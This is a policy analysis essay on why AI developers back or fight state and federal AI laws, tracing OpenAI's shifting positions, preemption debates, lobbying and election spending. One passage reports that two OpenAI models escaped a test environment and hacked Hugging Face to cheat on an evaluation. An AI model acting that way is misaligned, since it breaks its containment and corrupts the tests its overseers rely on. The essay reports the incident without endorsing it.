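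Higher prices are unlikely to be a serious problem. In the two-company example, an $80 fixed cost left the price unchanged, because neither company could make more money by charging more. Even if a developer with $5 billion in revenue passed on the full $9 million cost of yearly reviews, in proportion to what each customer spends, prices would rise by 0.18%. A startup that spent $200,000 a year on access to the model would pay $360 more.

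Delays could matter more, because a startup may have planned its product around a new model and has less money than a large company to cover its expenses while it waits. But its competitors would usually have to wait for the same model, so they would gain an advantage only if they used a developer that released its model on time or that the law did not cover.

Developers could also pass on duties through their contracts. To meet its own obligations, a developer might require customers to keep more records or restrict certain uses of its model. The extra paperwork would be harder for a three-person startup than for a bank. This is the most convincing version of Engine's argument, but checking it would require comparing developers' contracts from before and after the laws took effect.

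Startups have a stronger complaint about laws that apply to them directly. Engine reports that lawmakers introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in the 2026 sessions and that at least a dozen became law. Oregon's law lets individuals sue. Tennessee made it a serious crime to knowingly train AI for certain purposes, including emotional support, and allows damages of $150,000. A company with users in a dozen states may have to follow a dozen sets of rules. Working out what each one requires costs a company with one product about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million, so this cost favours large companies.

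Raising rivals' costs may therefore explain support for narrow harm laws better than it explains support for frontier rules. To block repeat uploads under the NO FAKES Act, a new video site would have to build or buy something like YouTube's Content ID before it had many users. YouTube's support for the bill fits this theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that compliance would be cheap for YouTube. Whether YouTube resisted an exemption for small sites would distinguish the two explanations.

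The California fight over SB 243 provides slightly better evidence. A coalition of startups wanted the bill vetoed, while two associations that represent large technology companies supported it. Company size could explain that split if the required safety procedures were mostly a fixed cost. But TechNet, which also represents large developers, never supported the bill, and the two associations that did had another reason to, because it was milder than AB 1064.

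## Seeking one federal law in place of many state laws

If Congress replaced a dozen states' AI laws with a single federal one, a company with users in all those states would have only one set of rules to follow. Even a company that generally opposes regulation may therefore ask for a federal law. How much it gains depends on whether that law is a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. A ceiling requires federal preemption, which means that the federal law overrides state laws.

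### How state laws create demand for a federal law

The best-known example is the American car industry. In 1985 Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued that car makers and the soft coal industry were partly responsible for the first significant federal air pollution laws. According to DeShazo and Freeman's summary of the argument in *Timing and form of federal regulation* (2007), state laws were becoming stricter and risked being inconsistent, so both industries sought uniform federal standards that would displace them.

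The car makers got only part of what they wanted. In 1967 Congress restricted the states' power to set their own standards, but let California keep tougher ones because it had regulated cars for longer and had severe smog. Three years later Congress passed strict new federal limits despite heavy industry lobbying, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)*. A company that asks Congress for a mild law therefore risks facing a stricter one later.

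DeShazo and Freeman call this kind of lobbying "defensive preemption" and found it again in climate policy. While Congress did nothing, states adopted renewable energy requirements and emissions limits, and companies began asking for a uniform federal law. Environmental groups wanted one too, because the state measures fell short of their goals. DeShazo and Freeman expected federal legislation soon, probably with a market in emission permits. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but it did not pass the Senate.

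Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, attributes federal environmental law mainly to competition between states rather than to industry's fear of inconsistent rules. In this account, heavily developed states that were already cutting pollution wanted minimum standards for the less developed states that competed with them for industry. Johnston argues that climate legislation failed because most states depended on coal or gas and would have lost from it. This explanation fits AI less well because a developer can't escape a state's frontier rule by moving its offices. Illinois's SB 315, for example, covers OpenAI and Anthropic, which are headquartered in California.

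A simple calculation shows why the choice between a floor and a ceiling matters so much. Suppose a developer expects ten states to pass frontier rules. Complying with the first costs $5 million a year, and adjusting to each of the other nine costs $1 million. There is also a 20% chance that one state will pass a strict rule costing another $100 million. A federal law would cost $10 million, and complying with it would also satisfy the duties the state rules share.

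| | Shared duties | Differences between states | Risk of a strict state rule | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | $5 million | $9 million | $20 million | $34 million |
| Federal floor | $10 million | $9 million | $20 million | $39 million |
| Federal ceiling | $10 million | None | None | $10 million |

The developer should oppose this federal law if it is a floor and campaign for it if it is a ceiling. It would even accept a ceiling that cost $30 million, six times as much as the first state rule.

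In this example, the ceiling saves the developer more by ruling out a strict state law than by ending the differences between mild ones, although companies usually talk about the differences. If every state copied the strictest law, that would satisfy a company that cared only about uniformity but not one that wanted leniency.

### Companies that already follow strict state rules

State laws can also make a company less hostile to a federal law by forcing it to pay some of the compliance costs in advance. For example, an electric utility that has already built wind farms to satisfy its state will pay less to comply with a national climate rule. Meckling and Trachtman (2023), in *The home state effect*, call this cost absorption. They also describe cost avoidance, in which a company sides with its state government on a federal question to stay on good terms with the officials who regulate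 it.

They tested this on 159 large American utilities and the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's 2015 limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Opponents challenged the plan in court, and utilities could join either side or stay out. Most stayed out, but those that took part divided according to how strong their states' climate policies were:

| State climate policy | Utilities that opposed the plan in court | Utilities that supported it in court |
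|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the median | 27% | 4% |
| Stronger than the median | 5% | 13% |

The relationship remained when they accounted for each utility's size and its coal and low-carbon plants. In a second test, membership in national coalitions for or against climate policy was correlated with the state's political leaning but not with its existing policies. Meckling and Trachtman suggest that utilities could estimate what the Clean Power Plan would cost them, whereas the coalitions were lobbying over future laws with unknown costs. Both results are correlations, so some other difference between states may have influenced the utilities.

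Cost absorption could help explain why OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 but welcomed work on a federal framework in 2026. SB 53 was in force by then, so a federal law with the same duties would have added little cost. But the effect should be similar for every large developer because SB 53 covers them all, so it can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about SB 53 before it passed.

Having already paid to comply with a state law also doesn't give a company a reason to insist on a federal ceiling, which would bar states from setting stricter rules. If a company has already paid to meet California's rule, a federal floor at the same level costs it almost nothing. A company that supports a federal law only if it overrides state laws is probably worried about what states will do next.

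### Harm laws as the price of federal preemption

A company that wants Congress to displace state frontier rules has to win over legislators who care about other AI laws. It can do so by leaving state harm laws in place or by accepting a federal harm law as part of the deal. Either approach would produce the pattern of 2024 and 2025, when companies backed narrow harm laws and fought frontier rules.

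Accepting a harm law in exchange for a federal ceiling may cost a company little. The ceiling is worth $24 million a year to the developer in the calculation, while an image-removal law cost a similar company $0.5 million in the earlier illustration. Accepting such a law would therefore pay for itself if it raised the chance of a ceiling by just over two percentage points. Unlike preemptive accommodation, this bargain could work even if the harm law and the frontier rules addressed different dangers.

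Congress came close to such a bargain in 2025. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes what companies had asked for in their submissions to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" national framework that would displace state laws. Google wanted a unified framework for frontier models, and Meta wanted to displace state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda". Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention federal preemption.

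House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, with no federal rules to replace the state ones. This went further than many companies had requested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt an instrument". Although Microsoft had not addressed the issue in its submission, the Financial Times reported that a lobbyist working for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was pushing for the moratorium.

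As support weakened, the Senate's negotiators cut the ban to five years. They also tried to exempt state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of people's names, likenesses and voices. Obsolete reports that the changes were probably a response to Senator Blackburn, a sponsor of both KOSA and the NO FAKES Act. LawAI concluded that the wording would probably not protect the intended state laws. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the whole provision.

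The episode shows that accepting harm laws can be a condition of federal preemption, but legislators set that condition, and companies may simply have gone along with it. Meta's position on KOSA fits the theory more closely. If Axios was right to link Meta's softer line in 2026 to a proposed deal on federal preemption, the company was prepared to accept a costly harm law it had long fought because it valued preemption more than blocking that law.

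The theory explains support for state harm laws less well. OpenAI supported AB 3211 in 2024, even though the bill would have added another state law and California could not offer federal preemption in return. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is also a weak example, because it became law without displacing state frontier rules. If endorsing it helped companies obtain preemption, that help would have had to come later, through goodwill in Congress.

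### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Trahan wanted more oversight. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes the draft as a trade between those positions.

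The House draft bill offered companies three years in which states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and have a licensed outside organisation audit them every six months. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In an op-ed quoted in Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, the sponsors argued that the bill would "establish one national standard" instead of protecting people in only a handful of states.

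The draft would have spared laws that apply to everyone and laws on what happens after a model's release. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, while SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 would be the most affected. The RAISE Act is a frontier rule that closely resembles SB 53. At first sight, the clause separates harm laws from frontier rules just as companies did in 2024 and 2025.

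The actual boundary is less clear. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes a document from Trahan's office that listed part of a California law on watermarking among the laws the draft would displace. Bullock thinks courts would also consider what a law does in practice, not only its wording. If a company could comply only by changing how it trains a model, the law would probably be preempted. That would include Texas's ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, and perhaps some states' chatbot laws for children.

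Whether the clause applies to a state law therefore depends mainly on whose work the law regulates. The clause would protect developers from state rules about building a model, whatever harm those rules addressed, but would let states regulate how people use it. The harm laws that burden AI developers least, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, follow a similar principle.

Bullock argued that the greatest loss from three years of preemption would be the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models become more capable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Bullock considered the federal rules the best yet proposed, but still thought the draft would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law. He also thought it politically unwise to threaten popular child safety laws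 in a bill that contained no child safety provisions. If he is right, companies that want federal preemption need to pair it with a child safety bill.

OpenAI called the two representatives' work "a productive step forward" and many of its provisions "worthy of support". NetChoice generally supported the effort to create a national law but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime", according to Roll Call. NetChoice's response is consistent with wanting lenient rules as well as uniform ones. OpenAI's praise was too broad to show which provisions it valued most.

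### What OpenAI asked the states to do

OpenAI commented on the draft in its July 2026 statement, in which Lehane explained the company's plan to build a national standard from matching state laws. He calls the plan "reverse federalism" and expects it to make a formal federal standard easier to adopt. He wants the state laws to share three elements: incident reports, independent audits, and a published safety framework with risk assessments.

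This was a large change from 2025, when OpenAI wanted a voluntary framework in place of state laws. The company now accepted mandatory duties, including the audits that SB 315 had introduced. It also did not explicitly ask Congress to override state laws, and it acknowledged that they "will not all be identical".

But the statement also sets an upper limit. Lehane warns of "policy creep" and "mission creep" and says states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. If every state followed this advice, OpenAI would get most of the benefits of a ceiling without an act of Congress. When Massachusetts considered going further than Illinois that summer, OpenAI asked it to copy Illinois instead.

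On other subjects, such as youth protection, energy and AI education, Lehane wants states to remain "laboratories of democracy". There is a reasonable case for treating these subjects differently, because assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon may require classified information that states don't have, while states have long experience of protecting children.

Lehane's complaint about a patchwork of state laws, however, applies at least as well to youth protection. The three state frontier laws resemble one another, and their heaviest duties fall on a few large companies. Chatbot laws vary more and reach many small companies, which he says a patchwork would hurt most. A company mainly concerned about inconsistent rules should want uniform chatbot laws first.

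OpenAI may tolerate different state laws on youth protection because it expects those laws to cost it less, or because it thinks opposing them would be hopeless. It may also see accepting them as a concession that would make agreement on frontier rules easier. The statement is consistent with all three explanations, and OpenAI has not said publicly that it would trade one kind of law for the other.

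### Does support depend on displacing state laws?

If companies support federal law mainly to escape state laws, their support should depend on the clause that displaces those laws. They should stop supporting a bill if legislators remove the clause, even if the bill's other requirements stay the same, and some of their support should return if legislators add one. A company that supports a federal rule because it is cheap to comply with, or because the company wants more oversight, should care much less about the clause.

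In July 2026 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require audits, incident reports, model cards (published descriptions of what a model can do) and risk-management frameworks. In a summary reported by Ripon Advance, the sponsors said the bill's uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

By December the politics had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two new proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

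Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would control releases most tightly, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding safety standards.

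| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Company positions |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Would have displaced most AI laws, with no federal rules in their place | Anthropic opposed it; Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly lobbied for it; OpenAI backed federal preemption |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Would have displaced laws on model development for three years | OpenAI praised many provisions; others unknown |
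| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules | OpenAI supported parts; others unknown |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Unknown |
| MONITOR Act | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Unknown |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Unknown |

The first three rows fit the prediction fairly well, especially for OpenAI. The last three can't yet confirm or refute it. MONITOR and SAFE AI were only days old in early December, so the lack of known positions doesn't mean companies were avoiding them. Both are also much stricter than the June draft, so if companies oppose them, the missing displacement clause will be only one of several possible reasons.

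The revised FRONTIER Act is a better test because it grew out of proposals that OpenAI partly supported. The strongest evidence would be a company's refusal to endorse the bill, despite accepting its duties, until Congress restored a ceiling on state laws. Even then, researchers would need to check whether the company was really objecting to the government's power to block models.

In September, members of both parties were negotiating a bill in the Senate Commerce Committee. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal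 standards". The letter shows that campaigners feared such a trade, but it is not evidence that the negotiators had agreed to one.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium in 2025, but the federal bill it drafted in 2026 would also displace some state frontier laws. The two positions are compatible, because Amodei had objected that the moratorium offered "no national policy as a backstop". Anthropic may accept federal preemption when it comes with federal rules. Its critics would say that the rules it proposed were too weak to justify displacing state laws.

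Companies may also want a federal law to protect them from the federal government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argues that a statute would provide a fairer and more predictable process. A company with this motive could support a federal law that left every state rule in place, and such support would be evidence against the displacement theory.

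### Do differing state rules cost money without adding safety?

Companies say they want one law because complying with many laws wastes money they could spend on safety. Differences between laws do add costs, because lawyers have to read every law and a company may have to file similar information in several formats.

Conflicts between state laws, where obeying one means breaking another, seem rare. Obsolete asked supporters of the 2025 moratorium for examples. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation, but gave no example of two laws that a company could not obey at once. When laws merely differ, a company can usually follow the strictest one everywhere.

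State laws on frontier AI differ little so far. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, while the Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours. A company that always reports within 72 hours, and sooner in an emergency, can meet all three deadlines. Illinois's audit requirement is a bigger difference, but a federal law with the same requirement would not save companies the cost of the audit.

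The claim that differences between state laws add no safety is also doubtful. If Congress had barred states in 2025 from exceeding California's requirements, Illinois could not have added the audits that OpenAI now lists among the essential elements of a national standard.

Companies have a stronger argument about who should enforce the rules. Bullock points out that Illinois gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules, so auditors there may compete by being lenient. He had the same worry about Anthropic's draft bill. The Commerce Department could license auditors and set minimum standards. xAI can satisfy California's law with a safety framework that describes its practices only in general terms, and a federal regulator could demand more.

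But this is an argument for federal rules, and a floor would provide them too. A ceiling is easier to justify if it displaces only state laws that serve the same purpose as the federal one. Bullock would accept replacing state laws with a federal one on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI. A ceiling this narrow would remove most of the duplication companies complain about and let states keep regulating whatever Congress had left out.

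Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that uncertainty about liability paralyses companies and that good regulation can speed up development. This supports the companies' request for a predictable national law more than it supports a ceiling on what states may require, because companies also gain certainty when states copy one another's laws.

Another reason for doubt is how companies behave when Congress considers federal rules. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, complained in 2024 that companies tell states to leave regulation to Washington and then make it impossible for Congress to act. He pointed to privacy, where California passed a law in 2018 despite warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and Congress still had not passed a national one six years later. Wiener would have good reason to reconsider if a company supported a demanding federal law on frontier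 AI and kept supporting it after the clause overriding state laws was removed.

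## Where the predictions differ and what the record shows

If a company kept supporting a federal bill after the clause overriding state laws was removed, that would fit sincere agreement but not a strategy of seeking federal preemption. Cases like this, where the explanations predict different behaviour, test them better than the pattern of 2024 and 2025 that they were meant to explain.

### The predictions side by side

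In the table, "early concession" means preemptive accommodation, and "late concession" means support for a law likely to pass anyway. Within each column, a cell marked ▲ conflicts with the cells marked ▼.

| Explanation | Predicts support for harm laws and opposition to frontier rules? | Timing of support | Which companies | Amendments they seek | Where they spend money | If the threat recedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
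| Low cost | Yes | Any time | Those that would pay least ▲ | Duties moved to others ▼ | Little, except against costly rules | Keep their position ▲ |
| Early concession | Weakly, because the two kinds of law address different harms | Before the stricter bill has the votes ▲ | Those the stricter bill would hurt most | A mild substitute ▼ | Against the stricter bill ▼ | Drop their support ▼ |
| Late concession | Yes, if harm laws looked surer to pass | Once passage is likely ▼ | All that the rule covers ▼ | The weakest version that can pass ▼ | Against the rule until it looks unstoppable ▼ | Drop their support ▼ |
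| Capture, Stigler's version | No | Early, because the industry wants the rule ▲ | Established companies together ▼ | Higher barriers to entry ▲ | For the rule ▲ | Keep asking for it ▲ |
| Corrosive capture | Half: opposition to frontier rules | Once the rule is weak ▼ | All that the rule covers ▼ | Fewer duties, weaker enforcement ▼ | On weakening the rule ▼ | Seek repeal ▼ |
| Raising rivals' costs | Half: support for some harm laws | Any time | Only those with a cost advantage ▲ | Duties that hurt competitors more ▲ | For the rule ▲ | Keep asking for it ▲ |
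| Federal preemption | Yes, if harm laws help to win votes | When state laws multiply | Those with users in many states ▼ | A ceiling on state laws ▼ | On Congress, and against state rules ▼ | Lose interest in a federal law ▼ |
| Sincere agreement | Yes, if executives worried more about deepfakes than catastrophe | When they become convinced ▲ | Those whose leaders are convinced ▲ | Duties that reduce the risk, even costly ones ▲ | For the rule ▲ | Keep asking for it ▲ |

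Four of the eight explanations predict the whole original pattern and two more predict half of it, so the pattern is weak evidence for any of them. The column on companies is more useful, because OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on SB 53, which is some evidence against explanations that predict all the covered companies will move together. The last column should separate the explanations best, but the threat of frontier rules has not clearly receded since OpenAI began to support them, so the record does not yet offer a clear test.

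### OpenAI's opposition in California

When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, it argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. The bill had passed the state Senate, but Newsom had not committed to signing it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had already proposed amendments that would require third-party audits from 2028, the year Illinois's audits are now due to begin. SB 1047 also contained much heavier duties, so OpenAI's opposition is poor evidence of its view of audits.

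OpenAI addressed SB 53 less directly. On August 11, 2025, its policy chief wrote to Newsom about frontier regulation without naming the bill. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code, and it had also agreed to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on testing its models. Under this proposal, it could have complied with California's rules without doing anything new.

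Lehane argued that state rules would duplicate other requirements, that states lacked the security expertise for the most advanced tests, and that inconsistent rules would help Chinese competitors. He also asked California to exempt smaller developers from requirements that large companies could bear more easily, which doesn't fit a plan to burden startups.

California adopted a limited version of the idea. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But signing a voluntary code is much easier than meeting an equivalent standard, and Lehane's letter alone doesn't prove that he influenced the law's text.

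By then the threat of regulation was probably greater than it had been with SB 1047, because SB 53 was lighter and had won unanimous committee votes, and the US Senate had just rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that opponents were now making their case mostly in Wiener's office instead of in public. A company making a late concession should have moved towards support. OpenAI moved a little, by asking for an easier way to comply, but remained opposed.

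### Two bills in Illinois

The next test came in Illinois, where Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a frontier AI bill on February 3, 2026. The official summary of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) lists published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and third-party audits of large developers. California already had a frontier AI law in force and New York had enacted one, so Illinois could realistically become the third state to pass one.

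In April OpenAI backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, describes it as a liability shield. A developer whose model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, would be liable only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly. It would have to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing this. Two law professors told Munis that the bill required very little of developers. One of them, Anat Lior, pointed out that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind.

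Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and supported Edly-Allen's bill. The two companies faced the same legislature and the same stricter bill, so the threat of that bill alone can't explain why they disagreed.

Corrosive capture explains OpenAI's endorsement of SB 3444 at least as well as preemptive accommodation does. The endorsement looks like preemptive accommodation because OpenAI backed a mild bill on catastrophic risk when a stricter one on the same subject was at an early stage. But the shield in SB 3444 could save OpenAI money, which gave it a reason to support the bill even if the stricter one had not existed. Late concession does not explain the endorsement, because experts thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

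OpenAI changed its position within about a month. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer, who told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Niedermeyer wrote that the company had backed the bill because it helped to align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbour for approval.

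This explanation is possible but not very convincing, because the shield was the most prominent part of the bill and an OpenAI spokesperson had told Wired in April that the company supported the bill's approach. Outside criticism is a more likely reason for the retreat. Bullock, for example, had called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

In the same week, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, the successor to Edly-Allen's bill.

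### What SB 315's audits add

According to Latham & Watkins, SB 315 will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor must see unredacted versions of the developer's published safety documents, though the developer can ban copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

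The audit tests compliance with the law and with the company's own framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass even if its models are unsafe. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply with the California and New York laws to need no significant new spending for more than a year. On cost alone, SB 315 was much easier for companies to accept than SB 1047.

After the governor signed SB 315, OpenAI's Ann O'Leary called the law "a serious and balanced approach" in a Daily Herald op-ed, *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*. She praised the audits because Illinois would not have to rely on companies' own claims that they had complied. Much of the industry opposed the duty that OpenAI accepted. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that three trade associations, NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill because there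 were no certified auditors or established methods.

Whether that duty was new depends on whether New York's RAISE Act already required third-party audits, and sources disagree. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed them among the requirements of the bill that went to the governor. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that the bill required audits as introduced, but the final version did not.

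As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but not to hire an auditor. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) to add yearly third-party verification, which would have been largely redundant if the law already required audits. Illinois was therefore the first state to require them, and OpenAI was endorsing a duty it did not already have in New York.

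OpenAI endorsed SB 315 before the final vote and may have helped to produce the nearly unanimous result, so the vote counts don't show that it was just accepting a bill that would have passed anyway. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* gives some credit to a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate, apparently OpenAI.

### Requests for stricter rules

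After Illinois, OpenAI began to ask for stricter rules. On August 21, 2026, it proposed additions to SB 53, the law it had opposed a year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

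The request came after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat in an evaluation. The incident did not trigger California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI was therefore asking for duties that would cover such incidents, including its own.

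Late concession explains the request poorly, because OpenAI was not responding to a pending amendment fight that it expected to lose. However, the company made the request ten days before California's legislative session ended on August 31, so it risked little by asking for a change that lawmakers would struggle to make that year.

On September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports. He also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature:

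| Bill | What it would do | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process to approve organisations that assess AI risks | Assessors and the state |
| AB 1405 | Set standards of independence and accountability for AI auditors | Auditors |
| AB 1864 | Require screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Gene-synthesis companies and equipment makers |
| SB 1119 | Protect children who use companion chatbots | Chatbot operators |

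Only SB 1119 put its main duties on companies like OpenAI, and all four endorsements came too late to help the bills through the legislature. Both facts fit the low-cost and late-concession explanations. But OpenAI's support for SB 813 put it at odds with other companies, since the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded opposition from several technology trade associations.

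Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills but had changed its mind "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported". The list may describe OpenAI's position in 2026, but it is misleading because it doesn't mention that OpenAI opposed the bill in 2025. Hacker and Pierson's warning about reading later statements back into the past applies here.

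On September 15 OpenAI backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. According to Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026), Lehane said OpenAI had told the sponsors that it could support independent verification bodies. CBS News said this was the first time the company had supported a federal law that would require third-party assessments.

### OpenAI's positions against the regulatory threat

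The ratings below use only evidence available before each statement. They are based on more than vote margins, but someone else could reasonably rate some of the bills differently.

| OpenAI's statement | Evidence available beforehand | Threat | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Bill had passed one chamber; governor uncommitted | Medium | Opposed |
| SB 53, August 2025 | Unanimous committee votes; Senate had rejected the moratorium; governor had vetoed SB 1047 | Medium to high | Opposed |
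| SB 3444, April 2026 | Stricter bill filed in Illinois; similar laws in two states | Medium | Supported the milder bill |
| SB 315, May 2026 | The same two laws; backing from safety groups | Medium to high | Supported |
| FRONTIER Act, September 2026 | Committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the House floor | Low | Supported parts |

The threat does not predict OpenAI's positions well. It was about the same for SB 53 and SB 315, though OpenAI took opposite positions on them, and it was lowest for the FRONTIER Act. The prospects for federal AI legislation had looked poor since June. House Democrats rejected the Great American AI Act draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A June executive order on frontier models set up only a voluntary government review.

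A defender of the threat explanation could answer that the danger to OpenAI came from the states. A mild federal law becomes more attractive as states pass stricter ones, even if Congress is unlikely to act. In that case, federal preemption explains the last row better than late concession does. Lehane's September statement gives this mixed support. He wanted states to converge on common safeguards that Congress could adopt, but added that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

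### Lobbying and election spending

Money can be better evidence than endorsements, because companies pay for lobbying and elections but can endorse a bill for nothing. The two AI developers greatly increased their federal lobbying between 2025 and 2026. The figures marked "about" or "under" are worked out from percentage changes in Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*:

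| Company | April–June 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under $1 million | About $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | About $0.6 million | About $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Meta | Not given | About $7 million | $5.99 million |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

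These totals don't show whether the companies were lobbying for or against frontier rules. OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. Stan also notes that both were preparing to go public and wanted goodwill in Washington. A company about to go public might support safety rules to reassure investors, a motive none of the eight explanations covers well.

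Election spending has a clearer direction. Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against state AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz back the group. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) reports that the group pledged $5 million in the Florida governor's race, about four times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026.

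Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs in 2025. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

| Company | Public position on frontier rules | Election money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported SB 53 and SB 315 | Supports candidates who favour safeguards |
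| OpenAI | Opposed until 2025, supported several in 2026 | None of its own identified here; its president funds opponents of state rules |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53 after passage | Funds its own super PACs |

Anthropic's donation supports the same policies as its endorsements, which is consistent with sincere agreement. But the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts the same spending, so the donation doesn't show which explanation is right.

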